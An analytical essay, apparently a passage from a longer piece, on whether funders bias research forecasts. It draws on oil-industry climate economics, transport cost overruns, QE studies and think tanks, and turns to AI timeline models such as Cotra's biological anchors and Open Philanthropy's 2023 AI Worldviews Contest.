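*Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) describes economists whom the American oil industry paid for more than two decades to estimate the cost of limiting carbon emissions. Most worked at the consulting firm Charles River Associates. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, commissioned the first study from the economist David Montgomery in 1991. In 1998 Montgomery and his colleague Paul Bernstein estimated that the Kyoto Protocol, the international agreement to cut emissions, would cost the United States $100 billion a year, ten times the Clinton administration's figure.

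Franta reconstructs the method from the published reports because the models remain private. A 1997 study of an international treaty followed roughly these steps.

1. Assume that the economy is already doing as well as it can, so that any limit on emissions must reduce output.
2. Project emissions without a treaty. The economists expected them to grow by about 60% in rich countries by 2030.
3. Work out how far energy prices would have to rise for people to use less energy and so meet the limit.
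4. Cap that price at the point where clean energy takes over. The economists assumed that clean energy would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much if it turned out cheaper than expected.
5. Convert the higher prices into lost output and jobs, and leave out any benefit from slower warming.

The fourth step alone can make a large difference. If a unit of fossil energy costs $1, replacing it with clean energy costs an extra $5 when the price ratio is six, but only 50 cents when the ratio is 1.5. Because of the last step, the study could not have found the treaty worthwhile, whatever the other numbers were.

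Bernstein later told Franta that the economists had done sound work on costs but that he regretted not being able to tell "the whole story". He thought the Petroleum Institute knew in advance that these models would show a cost. If so, the institute did not need to ask for a particular number. It could choose a model whose structure suited its interests, much as the makers of heart drugs chose researchers who counted arrhythmias.

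Franta (2017) had made a shorter version of this case in a newspaper commentary, and Montgomery replied in his own column. He argued that the analysis had left out no benefits, because scientists expected Kyoto to have no detectable effect on the climate for decades. He attributed the tenfold gap to the administration's assumption that the United States could buy large numbers of emission permits from countries where cuts were cheaper. He thought the treaty might not allow this, in which case the administration's cost estimate would rise by a factor of ten or more. He also cited official projections that wind and solar power would still cost more than gas in 2022, though this is a weak defense of assuming that they would always cost four to six times as much.

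Both sides therefore agree that the answer depended on the assumptions, but they disagree about whether the assumptions were reasonable. Knowing who funded the work cannot settle that. Some of Franta's own evidence doesn't fit a simple account in which industry funding leads to higher cost estimates. In 1991 the Department of Energy estimated that a 20% cut in emissions would require a carbon tax of $500 a ton, while Montgomery's study for the oil industry put the tax at $200.

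Bernstein also observed that the firm's work resembled that of other modeling groups, including one at MIT. Franta replies that fossil fuel companies funded the MIT group too. This shared funding may be a reason to worry about the whole field, but it leaves no group without such funding to compare the firm with, a problem we also face in AI forecasting. Franta, who has worked as a consulting expert in climate lawsuits, studied one group of economists because of its political influence. His history is good evidence of how a sponsor can benefit from a model's assumptions, but we can't infer from it how often this happens.

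### Forecasts by people who want to build

Transport projects have the advantage that their cost estimates can eventually be checked against actual costs. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the actual costs of 258 rail, bridge, tunnel and road projects, worth $90 billion, with the estimates available when officials decided to build. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects and were 28% higher on average across the whole sample. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

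Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". If forecasters were only making mistakes, their estimates should fall on both sides of the actual cost, and the errors should shrink with practice. They suggested that roads had smaller overruns because American highway money often follows a fixed formula, so promoters have less to gain from a low estimate. Later in the article, though, they say they have not finally proved that lying is the main cause.

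Plain optimism could also push every estimate the same way. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), another of Flyvbjerg's papers, objects that forecasters would have to learn very slowly to stay optimistic throughout the 70 years of cost data. It also cites two studies, one British and one American, in which forecasters and managers talked about deliberately skewing their numbers. These interviews are the most direct evidence of intent, but they cover far fewer projects than the cost data do. Flyvbjerg's later view is more mixed. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that most of the bias comes from optimism and similar errors in small projects, and from political pressure in large ones.

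The pattern can arise even when no forecast is biased. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, point out that we see actual costs only for projects that are built, and a low estimate makes a project more likely to be built. Suppose three possible railways would each cost $100 million, and each estimate is equally likely to be $80 million, $100 million or $120 million. The estimates are right on average. If the government builds whichever railway looks cheapest, it will pick one with an $80 million estimate 70% of the time, and the average overrun will be about 17%. An earlier version of the paper, *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013), used a database of real projects to show that this effect could be substantial.

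Practice would not remove such overruns, so their persistence over 70 years is weaker evidence of lying than it first appears. The same effect could occur in AI forecasting without dishonesty. If several teams build honest models and a donor or newspaper promotes the one with the most striking date, the best-known forecast will tend to err in the direction that made it striking.

The transport data also include no forecasts by disinterested people to compare with the promoters'. They do show that forecasts made to support a decision can be wrong in the same direction for decades, even in a field where the outcomes always become known. AI forecasters asked about 2045 get less feedback than transport forecasters do.

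### Belief with nothing to sell

A drug maker, an oil company and a railway promoter all profit from favourable findings. A philanthropy that funds AI forecasts usually has no product that depends on when AGI arrives. Its staff and the researchers they fund may still have strong views about AI, which raises the question of whether belief alone can influence a result.

In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, first circulated in 2024, George Borjas and Nate Breznau used an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and were asked whether immigration affects public support for welfare programs. The researchers had already stated their views on immigration policy. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, and the estimated effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

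Teams that favored immigration tended to find that it had a more positive effect on support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find a more negative one. Nobody had paid them to reach these results. The participants also rated one another's methods. Teams with strong views on either side received lower ratings, and their lower-rated models helped produce the gap between the two sides. This is close to a direct observation of beliefs affecting results through the choice of assumptions, because all the teams used the same data.

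This evidence has weaknesses. Few teams opposed immigration, so the results for that group come from a small number of researchers. Nobody assigned the views at random, so teams with different politics may also have had different training and habits. And when Breznau and many of the participants first analyzed the experiment in 2022, they reported that researchers' prior beliefs barely predicted their results, and that more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained even after they had cataloged each team's decisions. Those findings are compatible with a difference between the groups, because teams within each group can differ from one another far more than the groups differ on average. Belief may then shift the average of a literature while explaining little about any single paper.

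Trials of psychotherapy provide a longer record. Many of the researchers who run them invented, teach or practice one of the treatments, and psychologists call the resulting preference researcher allegiance. In 1999, Lester Luborsky and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between allegiance and outcome across 29 comparisons of treatments. Thomas Munder and colleagues later combined 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of about 0.26, which means that allegiance accounts for about 7% of the variation in outcomes. The second figure is a better guide because it draws on far more research.

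A correlation with allegiance is open to the same doubts as one with funding. A therapist may prefer a treatment because the evidence already showed that it works. Reviewers have also often judged allegiance from the published article, which its authors wrote after they knew the result. Enthusiasts may deliver their favorite treatment with more skill, so that their patients really do improve more. The result would then be accurate, but other clinics could not repeat it.

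These two literatures make it reasonable to expect that forecasters' beliefs affect their forecasts, but they do not establish that a donor's beliefs do. For a donor's beliefs to affect the forecasts, the donor would have to pick forecasters who share them, or forecasters would have to adjust to them.

### How the biological anchors model produces a date

Cotra published the spreadsheet behind her 2020 biological anchors report, so readers can see how much freedom an AI forecaster has in choosing assumptions. The model estimates the year in which developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. Better methods reduce the amount needed over time.

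Let $R$ be the computation required in 2020 and $A$ the amount a developer could then afford. If better methods halve the requirement every $h$ years, and the affordable amount doubles every $a$ years, the two meet after

$$t = \frac{\log_2(R/A)}{1/a + 1/h}$$

years. The numerator is the number of doublings that separate the two amounts, and the denominator is the number of doublings gained each year.

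Nobody has measured $R$, so Cotra estimated it in six ways, called "anchors". One is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. Another is all the computation performed by animal brains over the course of evolution. A third assumes an artificial neural network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The other three start from a network comparable to the brain and differ in how long the system must work at a task before it learns whether it did well.

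A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quoted the report's typical value for each requirement and how fast it falls. The dates in the table come from putting these values into the simple formula above, assuming that a developer could afford $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations in 2020 and that this amount doubles every year. The dates are illustrations, not Cotra's own results.

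| Anchor | Operations required in 2020 | Requirement halves every | Date from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 3.5 years | 2028 |
| Brain-like network, short tasks | $10^{31}$ | 3 years | 2035 |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 3 years | 2041 |
| Brain-like network, medium tasks | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2 years | 2041 |
| Brain-like network, long tasks | $10^{38}$ | 2 years | 2049 |
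| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 2 years | 2055 |

The largest requirement is ten trillion times the smallest, yet the dates are only 27 years apart, because exponential growth covers a factor of ten every two or three years. The full model also limits how far methods can improve and how much of the economy developers can spend, so it gives later dates for the most demanding anchors.

A forecaster then has to decide how much weight to give each anchor, with no measurement to show which weights are right. With equal weights, the median in this example is 2041. Someone who puts 30% on each of the first two anchors and spreads the rest evenly gets 2035, and someone who does the same with the last two gets 2049.

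The other inputs leave room for judgment as well. Take the anchor for medium tasks and change one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Change toward an early date | Change toward a late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations required | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 100 times fewer: 2037 | 100 times more: 2045 |
| Affordable amount doubles every | 1 year | 9 months: 2037 | 2 years: 2051 |
| Requirement halves every | 2 years | 16 months: 2038 | 3 years: 2044 |
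| All three together | 2041 | 2032 | 2066 |

Each change alone moves the date by a decade or less. If all three move it in the same direction, the range is 34 years. A forecaster could defend every one of these values. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by more than a factor of 100, and Cotra's own sources give a wide range of figures for how quickly methods improve. In one of them, researchers found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. For solving certain mathematical planning problems, the halving time was about 13 months. Older work on six areas of computing suggested 13 to 36 months.

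Cotra chose two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. These all imply slower progress than the 16-month and 13-month figures, and the slowest is outside the older range. Using 16 months for every anchor would make the dates in the first table two to five years earlier. One can argue for her choice, since progress may be faster on problems people have already solved than on those they have not, but another careful person could have chosen differently.

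### Two dates from one spreadsheet

Cotra's median was around 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, recalls going through her spreadsheet at the time and changing each input to the value he thought most accurate. He got a median of about 2030.

Yudkowsky thought this discredited the method. If the same model can give 2030 or 2050, he asked, why not admit that "the intuition comes first" and the forecaster then looks for inputs to match? Kokotajlo replied that working with the model seemed to have changed his intuitions, rather than the reverse, though he found it hard to be sure. He accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already think, and said that intuition is still central to his own forecasts.

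He recalled this years later, and we have no record of the order in which he changed the inputs or what he expected before he began. Even a complete record might not settle the matter, because forecasters naturally recheck their inputs when a date surprises them and may not when it matches what they expected. The final answer can therefore end up near the first guess without any dishonesty.

Another participant compared Cotra's model to the Drake equation, which multiplies several uncertain factors to estimate how many civilizations exist in our galaxy. Drake's original inputs implied between a thousand and a hundred million. The equation can be correct and still give a range this wide, because it breaks our uncertainty into parts without reducing it. Kokotajlo had a higher opinion of Cotra's model. He once compared it to climate models and argued that everyone's AI timelines should come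 from some variation of it, because people who disagree can at least say which input they disagree about.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was to the anchors themselves, since engineers don't have to build intelligence the way evolution did. A defender of the report conceded that its argument was "kind of crazy" in an absolute sense. The argument assumes that human inventions lag behind their natural counterparts by a roughly similar margin in different fields, and he described the written support for this as small and fragile. He still considered the argument better than the alternatives, which were mostly guesses.

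The same defender thought that the report's dates were too late mainly because Cotra's original model did not allow AI to speed up AI research before transformative AI arrived. Davidson's 2023 model added this feedback. Changing the values in the original spreadsheet cannot fully correct for the omission, and a reader who checks only the listed inputs would not notice it. Similarly, Montgomery and Bernstein's models left out the benefits of slower warming, and no choice of energy prices could make up for that.

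Cotra shortened her timelines considerably about two years after the report, and by 2026 she was writing that AI was already speeding up AI research. According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. Kokotajlo's 2030 looks closer to current opinion than Cotra's 2050 does, but current opinion is also a forecast, so it can't confirm either date.

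A funder's influence does not easily explain this history. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra when she arrived at 2050, and it also employed Davidson, whose model pointed to earlier dates. The argument described above is about whether Cotra's median guided the organization's grants, not about how she arrived at it. Other kinds of estimates, including surveys of AI researchers who had no connection with these models, moved earlier during the same years.

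Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. Differences in funding cannot explain disagreements between colleagues who share an employer. A forecaster who wanted to please a donor could move a date by decades using only defensible inputs, but forecasters with no such wish have moved it just as far. We therefore cannot tell from the inputs alone whether funding has biased a forecast.

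## Anticipating what a funder wants

The people who choose a study's assumptions may know whether they had a funder in mind, and researchers have asked them this in at least one field.

### Self-censorship in think tanks

Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, studied think tanks that write about foreign policy, including nuclear weapons. They first looked up who funds 45 of the most prominent ones. Of these, 58% listed money from companies that build or maintain nuclear weapon systems, 91% listed money from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and 56% listed both. Egeland and Pelopidas write that every think tank in the sample had at least one such donor, but these percentages imply that about 42 of the 45 did.

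This definition covers every member of NATO, so a small grant from Norway counts even if it paid for work on something else. The figures show that such money is common, but not that the think tanks depend on it.

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former analysts and four people who had managed grants for funders. All but one or two of the analysts said they had censored themselves. When asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers would dislike, one said they had done so "all the time". Analysts sometimes adjusted their language or conclusions, but more often they avoided a subject altogether.

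Direct interference was less common. One senior researcher resigned after a director canceled an entire project and cited pressure from its main funder. Another analyst had worked at a think tank that closed when its largest donor, a government, suddenly withdrew its funding. The analyst was sure the government was reacting to the think tank's critical work on deterrence. Hearing about even one such case could make other analysts cautious.

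Some of the funders' staff confirmed that they wanted this caution. A manager at a defense contractor hoped that grants would make recipients hesitate to contradict the company. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future".

The analysts disagreed about what would help. One thought having several donors made researchers freer, while another said it forced them to soften their arguments until no donor would object. An analyst whose main funder could not easily withdraw felt fairly secure, though only within boundaries. Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that funders' choice of whom to fund matters more than self-censorship, because analysts who support deterrence may well believe everything they write.

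Interviews with thirteen people cannot show how common any of this is. Egeland and Pelopidas did not intend the sample to be representative. They found some of the thirteen by asking earlier interviewees for suggestions, which tends to bring in people with similar experiences. The study also has almost no comparison group. It did not cover analysts paid by opponents of nuclear weapons, who might avoid a different set of topics, or university researchers, who might be just as cautious for fear of their colleagues.

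We also don't know what the abandoned projects would have found. The interviews are good evidence that anticipation happens, but we cannot use them to estimate $b$, the error it adds to published work. The interviewers are not neutral either. According to Egeland and Pelopidas's *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, the research program Pelopidas founded refuses money from nuclear stakeholders.

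### Economists who study their own employer

Economics has the comparison group that the think tanks lack. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have bought large amounts of bonds to support the economy, a policy known as quantitative easing. Both central bank economists and academics have studied whether it works.

*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 of these studies. On average, the studies found that bond buying had raised economic output by 1.57% at the peak of its effect. Papers written entirely by central bank economists put this effect 0.72 percentage points higher than papers by academics, after adjustment for the country and for the number and experience of the authors. For prices, the average estimated effect was 1.42%, and the gap was 1.28 points. All the central bank papers reported a statistically significant effect on output, but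 only half of the academic papers did.

Both groups mostly studied the same few policies, so different values of $\theta$ are unlikely to explain the whole gap. When Fabo and colleagues adjusted for the particular bond-buying program, the evidence became weaker, but every estimate was still in the same direction.

They then asked whether favorable findings helped the economists' careers. They ranked job titles on a six-point scale and followed 33 cases in which an author stayed in central banking and had a career update within five years of the paper. A one-standard-deviation larger estimate of the output effect was associated with a career outcome about 0.6 ranks better, where one rank is, for example, the step from economist to senior economist. An economist who noticed or suspected this pattern would have a reason to prefer large estimates.

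The career result is fragile, however. It was no longer significant when Fabo and colleagues included authors with no recorded career update, and they found no such link for estimates of the effect on prices. They also point out that an employee devoted enough to exaggerate the bank's success might work harder too, and be promoted for that.

The German central bank, the Bundesbank, is a useful exception because its leaders publicly opposed the policy. If economists adjust their findings to suit their employer, those at the Bundesbank should find smaller effects. Their estimated peak effect on output was indeed 0.88 points below the academics' average. This result rests on only two papers, but it is the one most worth confirming, because a general enthusiasm for government intervention among central bank economists cannot easily explain it.

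Anticipation may not explain all of the gap. Fabo and colleagues surveyed 24 central banks, and in nine of them managers review every research paper before its release. These managers may change conclusions themselves, or they may only catch mistakes. Selection could also contribute, if people who believe in the power of central banks are more likely to work for one.

In *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, Weale and Wieladek (2023), two economists with papers in the sample, disputed the main finding. They argued that a few very large estimates had distorted the comparison. When they used methods that give such outliers less weight, the difference between the two groups' estimates was no longer statistically significant, although central bank economists still described their results in more favorable language. One of Weale and Wieladek's papers in the sample dates from their time at the Bank of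 England, so they were also defending their own work.

Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied in a second paper, also called *Fifty shades of QE*, that the outliers came from credible studies and deserved full weight. Central bank officials and newspapers had cited several of these studies. The citations are a good reason to care about the studies, but they don't show that their estimates are typical.

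In a more useful test, also included in the reply, Fabo and colleagues compared the two groups across the whole range of estimates of the output effect, from lowest to highest. Central bank papers' estimates were higher throughout, by 0.77 points near the bottom of the range and 1.87 near the top, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. Central bank economists probably lean somewhat toward their employers' policies, but a few very favorable papers account for much of the measured gap.

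### When nobody can check the answer

An employer who sincerely wants the truth can still end up rewarding agreement. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) presents an economic model of how this happens. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the reasoning in plain terms, roughly as follows.

1. A boss needs to estimate something. An employee can investigate it, and will get a more accurate answer by working harder.
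2. The boss wants to reward hard work, but has only a rough estimate to compare with the employee's answer.
3. Nobody will ever learn the true value, so the boss pays more when the two estimates are close. This does encourage effort, because a careful answer will usually be nearer to the boss's estimate than a careless one.
4. The employee can now also earn more by finding out what the boss thinks and moving toward it.

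The fourth step makes the employee's report less useful, because the boss learns less that is new. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better to give up this kind of incentive pay to keep its workers honest. The same problem arises if the boss compares employees with each other, because each then gains by guessing what the others will say. Forecasters who review one another's work are in a similar position.

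Conformity is avoidable in theory. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can make a worker both diligent and truthful. But research grants are generally looser than the contracts in such models, and much of a grantee's reward is the chance of another grant.

The model also implies that the boss should keep quiet until the employee has reported. *Why Yes Men* points out that real bosses usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests this is because bosses have their own bosses, who will think less of them if their subordinates disagree with them. A reader replied that where they had worked, people were more likely to show off by disagreeing with management.

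A simplified illustration, which is not Prendergast's own model, shows how large the effect on a forecast could be. Suppose a forecaster honestly expects AGI in $h$ years, thinks the funder expects it in $f$ years, and has to choose a number $r$ to report. The forecaster dislikes straying from the honest estimate and also dislikes disagreeing with the funder, and so picks the $r$ that minimizes

$$a(r-h)^2 + b(r-f)^2$$

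Here $a$ is how much the forecaster cares about accuracy and $b$ is how much they care about agreement (in this illustration $b$ does not stand for bias). Setting the derivative to zero gives $a(r-h) + b(r-f) = 0$, so

$$r = \frac{ah + bf}{a+b}$$

The report is a weighted average of the two dates. If the honest estimate is 20 years, the supposed funder view is 10, and the forecaster cares a quarter as much about agreement as about accuracy ($b/a = 0.25$), the forecaster reports 18 years. A two-year shift would not make readers suspicious, and the forecaster might not notice it. Someone who gains by seeming independent would have a negative $b$ and report more than 20 years.

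Late feedback makes this worse because it lowers $a$. Forecasters want to be accurate partly because being wrong is embarrassing, and people care less about distant embarrassment. Suppose embarrassment is a forecaster's only reason to be accurate, and they discount the future by 5% a year. A check in 20 years then matters only 38% as much as one today. If $b/a$ was 0.25 with an immediate check, it rises to about 0.66, and the forecaster reports 16 years instead of 18. A grant renewal usually comes much sooner than AGI would in this example, so the forecaster has no similar reason to discount $b$.

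Real forecasters have other reasons to be accurate, including professional pride and the opinion of colleagues who can spot a bad argument. They also get some early feedback on predictions about next year's benchmark scores, so anticipating what a funder wants should bias trend estimates for the next year less than it biases timeline estimates.

Anticipating the funder's view can also make forecasters seem to agree more than they do. If three people's honest estimates for AGI are 10, 20 and 40 years, and all three think the funder expects it in 10, then with $b/a = 0.25$ they report 10, 18 and 34. The average falls from 23.3 years to 20.7, and the range shrinks by a fifth. A reader could mistake the narrower range for independent researchers converging.

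Guessing what a funder wants shifts the average forecast only if forecasters guess the same way. Suppose two people honestly expect AGI in 20 years, but one thinks the funder expects it in 10 and the other thinks the funder expects it in 30. If each moves their forecast two years toward the funder's supposed view, they will report 18 and 22, which average to 20. A funder whose views are unknown may therefore distort individual forecasts without moving the average.

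### What grantees knew of Open Philanthropy's views

At least one member of Open Philanthropy's staff seems to have understood this. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the discussion Yudkowsky started in December 2025, a commenter recalled working at CHAI, an AI safety research center that Open Philanthropy funded. The commenter had asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on some question, and the person declined to answer because they did not want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs".

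The commenter found this frustrating, and argued that people at the center had strong opinions and would not adopt a funder's views without question. An independent researcher would probably say this, but so would someone who had conformed without noticing. The commenter accepted that researchers might have conformed anyway.

This differs from Yudkowsky's recollection that staff had told him which views MIRI should address if it wanted funding. Both memories could be accurate, since they involve different conversations and perhaps different staff. Addressing a view also does not require agreeing with it. An applicant who expects AGI in ten years can explain why a project would still be worthwhile if AGI took thirty, without changing their own forecast.

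Withholding an opinion in conversation is also of limited use when the organization has published long reports on the subject. Anyone who had read Cotra's biological anchors report could guess that 2050 was a respectable answer.

Researchers may also follow a funder's views for reasons unrelated to money. The former CHAI researcher thought that some communities had deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, but mostly because they considered its staff good thinkers. The researcher compared this to Yudkowsky's readers' deference to him, and thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred. The comparison is fair because Yudkowsky's influence doesn't come from a large grant budget. If the researcher is right, people who never applied for a grant would also have moved toward Open Philanthropy's dates.

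The secrecy around the 2018 talk on short timelines, described earlier, did not come from the speakers worrying about displeasing a funder. But the person who recalled the talk thought such secrecy was a significant part of what Open Philanthropy signaled at the time. That signal could have affected what grantees believed their funder wanted.

Suppose a funder's staff privately expect AGI in 15 years, but its published work suggests 30. A grantee who honestly expects it in 20 years, with the same $b/a$ of 0.25, would report 19 if they knew the private view and 22 if they knew only the published one. In the second case, trying to agree with the funder would move the grantee further from the staff's private view. So even with a complete record of a funder's private beliefs, we could not tell which way anticipation had pushed its grantees.

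The same person wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they have to keep secret. A hash is a short code computed from text. It does not reveal the text, but the writer can release the text later and prove that it has not changed. If people had done this in 2018, we would not need to rely on their memories now.

This is all testimony from a few people about events several years earlier, and they had reasons to defend or criticize the organization. None of them said they had changed a forecast to please Open Philanthropy. The think tank analysts did admit to something similar, but they spoke anonymously to interviewers who had asked about it. People are unlikely to make such admissions on a public forum that future funders may be reading.

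### A contest to change the funder's mind

Open Philanthropy also tried paying people to disagree with it. In November 2022, Schukraft's *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* said the organization wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI. The idea came from a similar competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had just collapsed.

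Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Each essay had to address one of two questions:

- What is the probability that AGI is developed by January 1, 2043?
- If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees. Two-thirds of the score depended on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the relevant concepts. An essay could do well without moving a judge's central estimate, for example by changing how uncertain the judge was.

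This reverses the incentive in Prendergast's model, at least on paper, because entrants earned money by changing the funder's mind. But they still needed to know what the judges thought. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that nobody would tailor an entry to one judge's beliefs, but disclosed that the panel's estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. It added that its published work broadly represented the panel's views, so entrants could still learn what the judges believed as a group.

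In the comments on Schukraft and Favaloro's *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad objected that all the judges were the funder's employees. He wrote that a foundation would ordinarily put at most one or two of its own members on such a panel and fill the rest with outside experts. He asked whether the contest aimed to find compelling arguments or arguments that Open Philanthropy found compelling.

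Schukraft answered that he shared the worry about groupthink and that the organizers had considered outside judges. They decided against using them because they wanted essays that would update their own thinking, and an outsider would have a harder time representing their point of view. He expected most entries to come from people with much the same worldview as the staff. He also worried that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview.

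His answer makes sense if the contest was a way for Open Philanthropy to learn. But it also means the judges could assess an essay only by their own sense of what was convincing. An entrant who wanted to win had to find a disagreement the judges would take seriously, which is not quite the same as finding where they were wrong.

The contest drew 135 entries, and Schukraft announced the winners in September 2023. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed the idea that human evolution is evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI's abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with.

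David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won the second prizes. Wheaton put the chance of AI systems secretly deceiving their trainers at under 1% by default, and Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover by comparing it with other kinds of events. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won the third prizes. Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Bates examined how uncertainty about the inputs affects estimates of AI risk.

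The prizes upset one reader because Open Philanthropy appeared to be growing less worried just when the problem was becoming urgent. Two years later Yudkowsky made the stronger charge mentioned earlier, that the prizes had rewarded only comfortable disagreement, meaning arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. He thought this was predictable, and suggested that forecasters could also work out which kind of disagreement to offer.

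Schukraft had answered some of this when he announced the results. He wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that in some cases they liked how clearly an essay argued for a conclusion they rejected. He could imagine another reasonable panel picking different winners, and he asked researchers not to "overanchor" on these topics. Replying to a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, he added that the essays together had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He said it was not surprising that the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than the judges, because the organizers had wanted the best challenges to their worldview.

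That last point is only partly convincing. Essays could argue that the judges' estimates were too low as well as too high, and on both questions there was plenty of room for higher estimates. Yudkowsky, for example, thought Open Philanthropy was far too relaxed. It is also a little odd that the essays changed the judges' beliefs so little when that was the main criterion, though an essay could score well by changing one judge's mind or by clarifying a concept.

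Whether the results show a preference depends on what people submitted. If half of the good entries argued for more concern and half for less, the chance that all six winners would argue for less is $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%. If 80% of the good entries argued for less concern, it is $0.8^6$, or about 26%. To find out which case is closer to the truth, someone would have to classify the losing entries by direction and quality.

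One losing essay is weak evidence against the charge that the judges simply wanted to hear that AGI was far away. The forum page *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists a post titled "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", which is about as strong a statement of that view as such judges could have wanted. The judges may have found it too extreme to be a comfortable disagreement, as Yudkowsky's theory would allow, or they may just have thought other essays were better.

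For AI timelines, the contest is weak evidence either way, because five of the six winning essays were mainly about risk. One commenter in the 2025 discussion doubted that Open Philanthropy would have held the contest if FTX had not started one and then collapsed. The commenter also had the impression that Open Philanthropy's staff were not excited by the entries. The prizes could not have influenced the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended in October 2022, before Open Philanthropy announced the contest.

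## Whether AI forecasts lean toward their funders

To tell whether a forecast leans toward its funder, we need to know which answer the funder would prefer. A drug company wants its drug to work. The preferred answer is less obvious with AI, because almost everyone who pays for forecasts has reasons to like early dates as well as late ones.

### What each payer might want to hear

AI companies raise money by persuading investors that their products will soon be worth far more, and forecasting that AGI will arrive soon helps them do this. But a company that forecasts that its systems will outperform people within a few years more or less invites governments to regulate it. It can avoid this by saying that AGI is far away but that today's AI will still transform business. In a 2019 online discussion, one participant argued that this message keeps most of the benefits of hype without the drawbacks.

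Philanthropies that fund AI safety have a similar conflict. Early dates make their cause look more urgent and their past grants look wise. Before ChatGPT, though, early dates also made people look like cranks, which is a problem for a foundation that wants to influence officials and professors. Open Philanthropy's own publications also differed. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a third report, besides Cotra's and Davidson's, with much later dates than either, so a grantee who wanted to please the funder would have had three different forecasts to choose from.

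A government that wants to fund a national AI program or beat a rival can use forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. A government that has decided not to regulate AI would prefer to hear that the dangers are distant. University researchers attract grants and students when their field seems exciting, but many of them also have reason to be cautious in public because they remember the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field had promised too much.

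A funder's motives can be used to explain almost any forecast after the fact. If a philanthropy's grantees predict early dates for AI milestones, a critic can blame its wish to make AI seem urgent, and if they predict late dates, its wish to look respectable. Because funding bias could explain either result, neither is evidence of it. Testing for bias requires comparing forecasters who have different funders or checking forecasts against outcomes.

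### Jessica Taylor's argument and the replies

In a 2019 essay, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that money and politics push AI timelines toward early dates. She reasoned that someone asking for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and that an AI project is worth more if AI is close. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed his Human Brain Project with 1.3 billion euros, but the project never produced the simulation.

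Fear of rivals adds to the pressure. During the Cold War, the US Air Force used a "missile gap" that did not exist to argue for more missiles. In the 1980s, the Japanese government spent about $400 million on an ambitious AI project, which alarmed its competitors and mostly failed. Taylor thought similar fears about China or rival companies could justify more AI spending and more secrecy, which makes the claims harder to check.

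She also argued that the field punishes its critics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that the AI methods of the time were inadequate, AI researchers shunned him. When the psychologist Gary Marcus criticized modern methods, researchers objected to his manner and his claims to have had ideas first more than to his arguments. If optimists get funding and doubters are unwelcome, the public record will become more optimistic even if nobody lies.

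Most of the replies accepted that these pressures exist but denied that they were the main ones. In 2019 the respectable view among AI researchers was that AGI was far away, and people associated predictions of its early arrival with hype. Researchers who had lived through an AI winter feared that the field would lose its credibility and funding if there were another bubble. People who expected AGI soon also had the reasons to stay silent described earlier, including the fear of encouraging others to build AI.

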